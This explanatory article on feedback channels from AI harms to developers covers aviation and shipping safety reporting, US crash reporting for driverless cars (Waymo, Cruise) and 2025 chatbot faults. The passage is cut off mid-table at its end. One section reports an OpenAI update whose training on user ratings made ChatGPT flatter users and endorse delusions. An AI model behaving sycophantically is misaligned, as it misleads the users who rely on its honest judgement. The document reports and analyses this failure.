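# Feedback from AI harms to the developers of AI models

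## Why news of accidents reaches some industries and not others

Feedback from AI harms is the flow of news about damage involving artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as an injury, a lost job, a wrong diagnosis or a leaked secret, back to the people who can change those systems. The route the news takes is a feedback channel. Some industries have had good channels for decades, while others have had very poor ones. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, thought this partly explained why ships kept having the same accidents while airliners had fewer.

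News of harm caused by an AI system often has to pass through several companies before it reaches the developer, the firm or group that trained the model. Training means adjusting a program using large amounts of data until it can, say, write text or recognise pedestrians. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, is sometimes the same firm. But often a deployer such as a bank buys a product from a software company, which rents the model inside it from a developer the bank has never dealt with. A customer misled by the product will complain to the bank, if to anyone. The developer will hear of it only if the bank tells the software company and the software company passes it on, and neither has much reason to do so.

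### Perrow on ships and aircraft

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As he recounts in his later encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, four failures, each easy to handle alone, combined there and more than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow's main thesis is that serious accidents are "normal" in technical systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Such accidents may be very rare, but no amount of care will eliminate them. Interactive complexity means that failures in separate parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, with no slack in which to stop it.

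In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) call Perrow's view unnecessarily pessimistic. They point out that the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, meaning backup parts, which does add complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard altogether or simplify the design.

A less famous argument in Perrow's work matters more for AI. Most accidents, even in dangerous industries, are what he calls component failure accidents, in which something breaks or someone makes a mistake, the consequences follow in a predictable order, and people could have prevented it. Perrow argues that they still happen because of pressure to keep production going, investigators with a stake in the answer, and firms' ability to leave the public with the losses. The strength of these forces varies by industry. He called shipping an error-inducing system,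 one whose structure produces errors and hinders learning from them. Commercial aviation was his main example of an error-avoiding system, where people gain from finding and correcting mistakes.

The wreck of the tanker Torrey Canyon in 1967 is an example of the marine cases. An agent for British Petroleum had told the captain that if he missed high tide at Milford Haven, in Wales, he would have to wait five days for the next suitable one. The captain took a route through the Scilly Islands that saved about six hours. He was going at full speed when fishing boats kept him from making his last turn on time. When the helmsman then turned the wheel, the ship didn't respond because the captain had left it on automatic steering. The captain switched to manual too late, and 100,000 tons of oil ended up along the coasts of the English Channel. Perrow admits that we don't know why the captain made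 several of his choices, but he thinks the schedule clearly played a part because it used up the slack that might have saved the ship.

An investigator could easily stop at the forgotten switch, and the choice of whom to blame also determines who gets the news. Perrow writes that operators, including airline pilots and ships' officers, are generally the first to be blamed. If the operator was at fault, the company needs only to replace or retrain the operator, and nobody has to reconsider the ship, the schedule or the rules. James Card, a rear admiral in the US Coast Guard, wrote in *Prevention through people* (1995) that people cause up to 80 percent of marine casualties, the industry's term for accidents at sea. The National Academies' *A Human Systems Perspective on Marine Navigation and Piloting* examined similar lapses and concluded that the traditional structure of command aboard ship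 "induces rather than reduces" the potential for human error. Both can be true, but only the National Academies' explanation gives a shipowner or ship designer something to fix.

Perrow argues that shipping tolerates accidents that airlines do not largely because of who gets hurt. A contributor to *Why Ships Keep Crashing*, a discussion on the mariners' forum gCaptain, collects the relevant passages of his book. In shipping, the identifiable victims are "low status, unorganized or poorly organized". The victims of pollution and toxic spills are anonymous and random, and the effects on them are delayed. Perrow adds that elites do not sail on Liberian tankers. (Many foreign shipowners register their ships in Liberia.) Owners can also be hard to hold liable, because they can register a ship in a country with light regulation, pay its income out to a parent company, and liquidate the subsidiary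 if a large claim arrives.

Airlines face pressure from a pilots' union, members of Congress who fly, lawsuits that are easy to bring, and customers who can stop buying tickets. After a crash, everyone can quickly identify the victims and the airline. Another post in the discussion attributes to Perrow the point that the union pushed back when federal crash investigators blamed an accident on pilot error and looked no further.

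One mariner in the thread objects that the comparison is unfair, because the big American passenger airlines are the top of their industry and some freight pilots fly aircraft that badly need repairs, just as some tug crews work on tugs in the same condition. That seems right, and if anything it supports Perrow's argument. Freight and airline pilots use much the same technology under the same regulator, and the obvious difference is that airline pilots carry passengers.

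### Who can make themselves heard

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow sorted victims into four classes by their relation to the system, as Dick Piccard (2011) describes in his *Book Review*. First-party victims are operators, who run the system or work on the site. Second-party victims are users, who ride on it or deal with it without controlling it, such as a ship's passengers. Third-party victims are bystanders, such as people living where an airliner crashes. Fourth-party victims are future generations, including unborn children harmed by radiation or toxic chemicals. Perrow thought that the people at risk grow more numerous, get less in return and know less about the danger as one moves from operators towards future generations.

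Victims further removed from a system are generally less able to complain about it, though their ability doesn't decline steadily. Operators understand the machine and see near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Whether anyone listens to them depends on their standing. A unionised airline pilot can refuse to fly and keep the job, while a deckhand often can't refuse to sail. Users can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere if they know what hurt them. Bystanders first have to find out who harmed them. Future generations can't complain at all, so people alive now have to do it for them.

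Airliner accidents harm almost only the people best able to draw attention to them. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 551 accidents to commercial airliners from 2020 through 2024, or about 110 a year, of which about 12 were fatal. The fatal accidents killed an average of 173 passengers and crew members and 2.2 people on the ground each year, so the airlines had lists with the names of nearly all the dead.

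AI harms are spread more widely over Perrow's classes of victims. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice is a user. A job applicant whom a screening program ranks too low is a bystander to a deal between an employer and a software vendor, and may never learn that a program was involved. Perrow left out what he called run-of-the-mill pollution, because factories emit it in normal operation and his subject was accidents. A diffuse harm, one spread so thinly over many people that no single case stands out, looks much more like pollution than like an accident. His account of who gets heard still applies to it, probably more strongly, but he did not work out that case.

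### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The aviation industry hears about crashes from angry passengers and lawyers. It also has a channel for reporting events that hurt nobody, which was created because a warning about a hazard had stayed inside one airline. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after a confusing chart and a misunderstanding of messages from air traffic control. The investigation found that United Airlines had already warned its own pilots of the hazard through an internal reporting programme, which TWA did not have.

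The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had tried to collect such reports in the late 1960s. The scheme was supposed to be non-punitive, but pilots and controllers did not support it, presumably because the FAA could also take away their licences. After the Virginia crash the FAA tried again, this time with NASA supervising. NASA had no power over anyone's licence, and it hired an outside contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, to run the work. People who reported got immunity except in extreme cases. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, dates from 1975, and when Perrow wrote about it, it was receiving over 4,000 reports a year on incidents and near accidents. He credits its success to the combination of independence and immunity.

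Staff analyse each report and remove identifying details before it enters the public record. A crew at one airline can therefore learn from a mistake at another without knowing who made it. Perrow used the reports in his own research and was struck by how readily people blamed themselves. He called the system a "political" data source in some respects, as he thought all accident reporting is, but saw no reason to doubt its overall accuracy. He added that it would be extremely beneficial for nuclear power and marine transport to have a similar system.

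The volume of reports has grown about thirtyfold since then. In April 2026 the system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, reported that NASA was receiving more than 10,000 a month and had received over 2.3 million in total. Most come from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers, mechanics and drone operators. Reporting is still voluntary and confidential. Over the system's first forty years, NASA received about 1.4 million reports and sent more than 6,200 safety alerts to the FAA and others who could correct the problem, roughly one alert for every 225 reports. NASA also manages a similar system for railways.

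An industry can collect reports of danger and still fail to act on them. On January 29, 2025, a passenger jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, and 67 people died. Early in their investigation, federal investigators noted an overabundance of close calls around the airport, according to the Boeing Center for Aviation and Aerospace Safety's *Annual Report 2025*. The report lists finding out why the industry missed the warning signs among the centre's tasks. Somebody had recorded the close calls, but no one with the authority to move the helicopters had put the records together.

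Reporting does not fully explain aviation's safety record. Dulac and colleagues attribute the safety of air traffic control to deliberate decoupling. Controllers divide the sky into sectors that barely interact, limit handovers between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake before it causes an accident. Perrow also noted that separation rules had loosened the coupling in air traffic. It is hard to say how much of the record is due to reporting and how much to spacing. The evidence for the reporting system is the particular hazards it revealed, which is weaker than a comparison of accident rates with and without it.

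### Shipping after the Exxon Valdez

If Perrow was right, shipping should get safer when its victims become harder to ignore. The grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in March 1989 is a reasonable test case. Perrow did not count it as one of his inevitable accidents, because he thought the people involved had made large mistakes and could clearly have avoided it. But it was unusually well publicized, because television cameras filmed the oil coming ashore, local fishermen went to court, and the ship carried the name of one of the best-known companies in America.

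Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year, which raised shipowners' liability for spills and began to phase single-hulled tankers out of American waters. International rules were also changing, partly because of passenger deaths. The official inquiry into the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British ferry that capsized in 1987, was one precursor of the International Safety Management Code, which the UN's shipping agency introduced in the 1990s. According to Martin Shaw's *What's Behind Human Error*, the code required owners to write down operating procedures, maintain their ships systematically, and submit to audits by the country of registration. They also had to appoint a Designated Person Ashore to see that the company properly addresses concerns from the crew, which created a narrow channel for feedback.

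Tanker incidents fell between 1990 and 2002 or 2003, by an amount that Shaw, a marine engineer, calls creditable, so an error-inducing industry can improve. But the new liability law, the code and inspections by the oil companies that charter tankers all arrived within about a decade, so we can't tell from the trend alone which of them caused the decline. Shaw gives most of the credit for the early gains to the simplest measure, which was writing down what good operators already did and having inspectors enforce it. Later gains were smaller. With fewer accidents to compare, analysts struggled to find patterns, and the only common cause they could still identify was error by seafarers.

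Shaw's account of blame is consistent with Perrow's. After a serious accident, a shipowner can lose the right to limit liability if the owner's own systems were at fault, so the owner does better if the crew is found at fault. Fear of punishment may also discourage seafarers from reporting. Bonuses for low injury counts can also lead people to leave some injuries unreported and spend time arguing that others belong in a milder category. In 2009, 34 years after American aviation got its reporting system, Jeffrey Bixler was still proposing a maritime version in *Expansion of the Reporting System Paradigm to the United States Maritime Industry*. He based his case on eight recent accidents that he believed revealed the gap.

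Shipping got safer largely through disasters and the rules that followed them. This can work, but only when a disaster is conspicuous enough to make legislators act, so it does little for harms that never attract much attention.

### Six steps from harm to fix

For an AI harm to improve the model behind it, six things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone links it to an AI system.
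3. Someone traces it to a particular model and version.
4. The news reaches the developer.
5. The developer acts on it.
6. The fix reaches the people who use the system.

An airliner crash is obvious, and the wreckage carries the maker's name and a serial number. Harm from software can be harder to recognise and trace. A patient given bad advice by software may not realise it was wrong, or may blame a doctor. Even someone who suspects the software may not know which company's model it uses. Attribution means establishing which system, version and organisation contributed to a harm. No one is clearly responsible for doing this, since victims lack the records and the companies that have them may prefer not to look.

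The later steps depend heavily on where the model runs. Most people who use a chatbot are using a hosted model, which runs on servers that its developer or a partner controls. The developer can change a hosted model for everyone at once, so a fix may reach users within hours. Being able to change the model this way also makes harms harder to trace. If the developer updates it without telling users, a person trying to reproduce last month's harm may be testing a model that no longer behaves as it did.

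An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download and run. People can modify it or train it further, and the resulting derivative may have a new name and behave quite differently. Tracing a harm then involves working out which model the derivative was made from. The original developer can publish a corrected version, but copies already on other people's machines stay the same unless their owners replace them.

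Losses along the chain multiply, so a developer can hear of few harms even when no single rate sounds disastrous. In an invented example, AI causes 10,000 harms. People notice 50% of them (5,000), link 40% of those to AI (2,000), and trace 50% of those to a model (1,000). The developer hears of 30% of those, which is 300 harms, or 3% of the total. Fixing any one step completely would still leave most harms unreported. The developer would hear of 1,000 if every traced harm were reported, or 600 if people instead noticed every harm.

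Three hundred might still be plenty. One report about a confusing chart, sent to the right airline, could have been enough in 1974. Much depends on which 300 they are. Suppose that 2,000 of the invented harms are conspicuous, for instance a chatbot that threatens its user, and 8,000 are quiet, for instance a screening program that marks down good applicants. The totals at each step are the same as before, but the two kinds drop out at different rates:

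| Invented example | All harms | Conspicuous | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms that occur | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Someone notices | 5,000 | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| Someone links it to AI | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 |
| Someone traces it to a model | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| The developer hears | 300 | 270 | 30 |

A developer who relied on these reports would conclude that 90% of the harms were conspicuous, when the true share is 20%, and would probably assign engineers to work on threats. In a random sample of just 100 of the 10,000 harms, about 20 would be conspicuous, and 95% of such samples would contain between roughly 12 and 28. That estimate is rough, but it would correctly show that most harms were inconspicuous. Collecting more reports through the old channel wouldn't help, because ten times as many would include 2,700 conspicuous harms and 300 inconspicuous ones, and the developer would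 become more confident in the same wrong estimate.

Biased reports are still useful because a single one can show that a fault exists. The aviation system, which is also voluntary, is useful largely for that reason. But biased reports are a bad guide to how common a fault is or which one to fix first. Perrow noticed a related bias in accident investigations. If investigators find conditions A and B at a plant that blew up, they blame A and B without checking the plants that had both and did not blow up.

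Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news stories, so they mostly collect conspicuous incidents. A developer could get a fairer sample by picking conversations or decisions at random and following up on the results, but this is slow and intrudes on people's privacy. Regulators can also require companies to report every event of a defined type, whether or not anybody complained, as American regulators do for certain crashes of driverless cars.

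## Driverless cars: harms that name their maker

In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can demand recalls, first issued the order that requires crashes of driverless cars to be reported. Older rules would have missed many of these crashes. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, carmakers under those rules reported deaths and injuries only once a quarter, and only after an outsider had alleged a defect. Their reports did not identify which cars could drive themselves.

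### The Standing General Order

Standing General Order 2021-01 applies to automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and to Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with an automated driving system and nobody at the wheel. Millions of ordinary cars have Level 2 systems.

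NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), now in force, requires a company to report a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. The company has five days if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or anyone else outside a car. For cars with an automated driving system, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed. The company must report less serious crashes of these cars monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the car hit something, or if no other vehicle was involved.

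The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from the car's data, a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The company must report even unverified allegations. Firms that report late, incompletely or untruthfully risk fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The form has fields for the vehicle's identification number and the version of its automation, so a harm can be traced to a model and version. It also has fields for a written account of the crash and for whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions its maker designed the system to handle).

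The order binds only the companies it names. There were 106 of them in May 2026, including suppliers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm as well as carmakers and taxi operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). To estimate the paperwork, NHTSA forecast that these companies would report about 5,425 crashes of automated driving systems a year, roughly half of them on the five-day track, and submit another 3,704 reports a year about Level 2 systems. It said the Level 2 figure matched what it had been receiving.

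The 2025 amendment made the duties lighter. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update, and they complained that this forced them to keep staff on call at weekends. NHTSA agreed to five days, partly because its own staff often did not follow up for several days, and partly because most firms contact the agency directly after a noteworthy crash. For example, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, the company contacted NHTSA the same day and sent the formal report five days later (NHTSA, 2026).

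NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists other changes. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report in months with nothing to report, and if several firms share responsibility for a car, generally only one of them has to report its crash. The $1,000 threshold is also new. The law firm Sidley wrote in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the amendment "significantly eases" some of the obligations, after speculation that the government would scrap the order.

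The extra four days probably do little harm. Dropping the duplicate reports is harder to judge, because a second company's account can be used to check the first. NHTSA says that duplicates rarely helped and sometimes confused its staff, and that a second company must still report if it has materially different information.

### Waymo and the school buses

The order did not produce reports of the best-documented fault in driverless taxis so far, because the cars had not hit anything. In Texas, as in other states, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the signals end. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so.

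Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

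Waymo and NHTSA found out about the problem separately. Waymo's own monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on September 22 and then carried on too early, which the company later identified as the first known case. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus and past children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the news and opened an investigation on October 17. Its opening file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists that one incident and no complaints from the public. The investigators inferred that there had probably been others, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

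The best evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district had installed cameras on its buses to film drivers who pass illegally. Education Week (2026) reported that the district gave the recordings to the police. The footage also showed which cars were Waymo's, though the cameras had not been installed for that purpose. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, has put illegal passes by all drivers at a little over 7,000 a year. Waymo could change the behaviour of all its cars, while human drivers have to be ticketed and persuaded one by one.

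Waymo told the Austin school district on November 5 that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. Later that month, the district's lawyer replied in a letter that NHTSA placed in its investigation file (Austin ISD, 2025). The district had by then counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's assurance. Waymo had only started to install the fix on November 5, so some of the cars involved in those five passes may still have been running the old software.

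The head of NHTSA's defects office then emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on December 5 but refused to suspend service around schools (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The company believed its updates were sufficient.

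| Date in 2025 | Days since first known case | Event |
|---|---|---|
| September 22 | 0 | Waymo's monitoring picks up a car that drove on too early |
| October 17 | 25 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | 38 | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| November 5 | 44 | Waymo starts updating its cars |
| November 17 | 56 | Waymo finishes updating all 3,067 affected cars |
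| December 10 | 79 | Waymo files the recall with NHTSA |

By the time of the recall, every car had already had the new software for three weeks. But the recall put the cause, the affected versions and the dates on the public record. It also gave NHTSA a specific claim to check, that Waymo had fixed the defect by November 17.

Counts of the passes differ because they measure different things. In its recall report, Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, all between September 25 and November 14. Austin counted every illegal pass it could document and had reached 23 by late January. Schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo reported no collisions connected to the fault.

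### Whether the new software worked

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes one case. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person Waymo employs to advise its cars in uncertain situations. The question was whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

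This was at least partly a new failure. The car had stopped correctly, and a person gave the wrong answer. Correcting how the software weighs blocking a bus would not have prevented it.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall's remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* (2026) states that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after November 17, 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, puts the number of vehicles covered at 2,895. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The total number of incidents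 is confidential.

Most of the passes happened after Waymo's update, so the update did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, and the investigation went on for almost a year afterwards, so even a much lower rate could have produced more passes in the longer period. Working out the rate would require the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after the fix, which NHTSA has not published. The query is also supposed to establish why the passes continued, which matters because a leftover software fault and careless remote assistants need different remedies.

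People outside Waymo can argue about whether the fix worked only because the cameras stayed on the buses. Otherwise, they would have had to rely on the company's own monitoring.

### Why the route was so short

Most of the difficulties that delay news of AI harms were absent here. Bystanders can see a car pass a stopped school bus, know this is illegal, and recognise the car as a Waymo. The car's sensors and computers record what happened, so engineers can compare the event with others and look for a common cause. Waymo both trains the software and operates the taxi service, so a complaint about the service is also a complaint to the developer. Because Waymo owns the cars too, it can send a correction to the whole fleet without asking other owners to do anything.

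Some of Waymo's other recalls moved faster or slower than this one. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that encountered an impassable flooded road on April 20, 2026. The company changed its operations the same day. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA had opened an investigation into Waymo's driving system in May 2024, citing incident reports, and the first release not covered by the recall came about six months later, in November 2024. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 had driven into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026).

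Level 2 systems lack some of these advantages. The law is the same and the harm is still a car crash, but the cars belong to private owners. On its page about the order, NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. Many of these cars record little about whether the system was on, and some cannot send the data to the manufacturer. If the owner doesn't mention the system, the manufacturer may have no reason to suspect it was involved. The agency therefore says that its data should not be treated as representative of all crashes. A company with good data links can also appear to have more crashes than a rival only because it hears about more of them.

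### The Cruise crash

The same short route gives one company control of nearly all the evidence. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

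Cruise staff met NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles and the San Francisco mayor's office the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to a later review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. The staff did not bring it up. They meant to rely on a video of the crash to show it, but poor internet connections disrupted the video in some of the meetings. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left out the dragging.

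Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone. Federal prosecutors took a harsher view, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The California department that issues permits for driverless cars said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. On October 24, 2023, it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, and Cruise stopped driverless service across the country within days. In early November, five weeks after the crash, the company recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that a car would stay still after such a collision. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

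Cruise knew what its car had done by the next morning, and it filed its recall in less than half the time Waymo later took to file one over school buses. Cruise might not have moved so fast without the suspension, which came two weeks before the recall. A developer that knows about a harm still has to decide how serious it is, and regulators can challenge that decision only if they know what happened.

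The official penalties were small. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reporting and paid a criminal fine of $500,000. Losing its permits and the trust of regulators did much more damage. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and the following month the company dismissed other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. These losses probably do more than the fines in the order to deter other firms from reporting incompletely to NHTSA.

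### What the reports leave out

In 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on the order. Most commenters wanted to keep it but proposed changes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting "essential to the agency's safety mandate". The agency rejected nearly all the changes, at least for now, and gave its reasons in the May 2026 notice.

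Some commenters wanted independent checks on what companies report, which the Cruise case seems to justify. NHTSA replied that verification would delay the first report, which is supposed to arrive while the evidence is fresh. It also said it compares companies' reports with police records, news stories and complaints, and investigates some crashes itself. This answer is reasonable for a crash on a city street, which usually has witnesses and a police report, but less reassuring about details that only the car recorded.

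Others objected to redactions. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders need the version to tell whether a cluster of crashes followed a particular update, and they often need the account to tell what went wrong. NHTSA says that federal law forbids it to publish trade secrets and that it has limited confidentiality claims to these three items. Its own investigators see the unredacted reports, so redaction doesn't reduce what the regulator learns from a company. But it makes it harder for developers to learn from each other's crashes, whereas airline crews can learn from each other through the anonymised reports that NASA publishes.

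The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven. A firm with 100 crashes in 100 million miles has a far better record than one with 10 crashes in a million miles, but the published reports would show only the number of crashes. NHTSA says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is fair for finding defects, but it is harder to check whether a fix has worked without mileage, as the dispute over Waymo's school-bus update shows.

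One commenter wanted NHTSA to exempt Level 2 systems from reporting altogether, but NHTSA answered that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. Others wanted lower thresholds, so that companies would report more of their minor crashes, or near misses. NHTSA replied that reports of minor bumps rarely prove useful and that reporting near misses would add to companies' work. It relies on complaints and news stories to learn about incidents that companies don't have to report.

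The school bus case tests that last argument, because news coverage filled the gap by alerting NHTSA within a month. But those offences were conspicuous, involved children and were caught on camera. A car that often came too close to cyclists without touching them would meet no reporting threshold and might never make the news. Waymo's engineers could find the pattern in their own data, as they found the increase in cars passing school buses, but the order would not require them to report the near misses. Waymo would have to notify NHTSA only if it concluded that its cars had a safety defect.

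## Two chatbot faults of 2025: one caught in days, one in weeks

Like Waymo, the developer of a chatbot usually runs the service itself, so users can complain to it directly and it can make corrections itself. But a bad answer doesn't break a traffic law, and chatbots have no equivalent of NHTSA's crash form. In 2025 two developers released changes that made their chatbots worse, and both relied heavily on users to discover the problems. OpenAI began withdrawing a version of ChatGPT that flattered users four days after its release began. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, took 30 days to fix the first of three faults in the systems that run its models.

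### The flattering update

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had launched the model in May 2024 and had since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, all under the same name.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such an update. Engineers first train the model on examples of good responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. The weight engineers give each signal shapes the model's behavior.

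The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (flattering people and telling them what they want to hear) in check. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which wrote only that the changes "may have played a part".

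The thumbs buttons are also a feedback channel, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a person whose bad business plan has received lavish praise may well press thumbs-up, and training on these ratings teaches the model to give more such praise.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally had good results, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had tried the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. An A/B test that measures whether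 people like the answers is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because sycophantic answers can please users.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained publicly, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Free users got the old model back first and paying users later on April 29, according to The Decoder (2025).

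It is unclear how much the public complaints contributed to the decision, though they probably made it easier. OpenAI says it spent the weekend monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, so its staff were already watching when the complaints arrived. The company had the best early evidence before the release, from its own testers.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already had a whole section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out to Fortune (2025). But OpenAI had not turned that section into a test that could stop a launch.

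After the rollback OpenAI promised to add one. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results looked good, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it now promised to announce subtle updates too, with their known limitations. It added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, a use that has since come up in lawsuits over chatbots and suicide.

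### Three faults at once at Anthropic

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes all three faults to the software and settings that deliver the model's answers, not to retraining. Claude runs on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and customers can reach it through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each combination of chip and service needs its own tuning.

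The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. Only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted at first. On August 29 a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. A user who had landed on a wrong server would probably stay there for follow-up questions. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in that period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests never passed 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

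On August 25, Anthropic put a faulty configuration on its servers with Google chips. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and this fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in that context. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

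The third fault also concerned the choice of the next token. A model gives every possible token a probability and then picks at random among the most likely ones. Sorting the probabilities is slow because they are spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the top ones. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, which could leave out the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a similar symptom, and it happened to hide the deeper bug. In late August, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

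| Fault | Began in 2025 | Models affected | Fix | Days from start to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4 | 30 |
| Out-of-place characters | August 25 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | September 2 | 8 |
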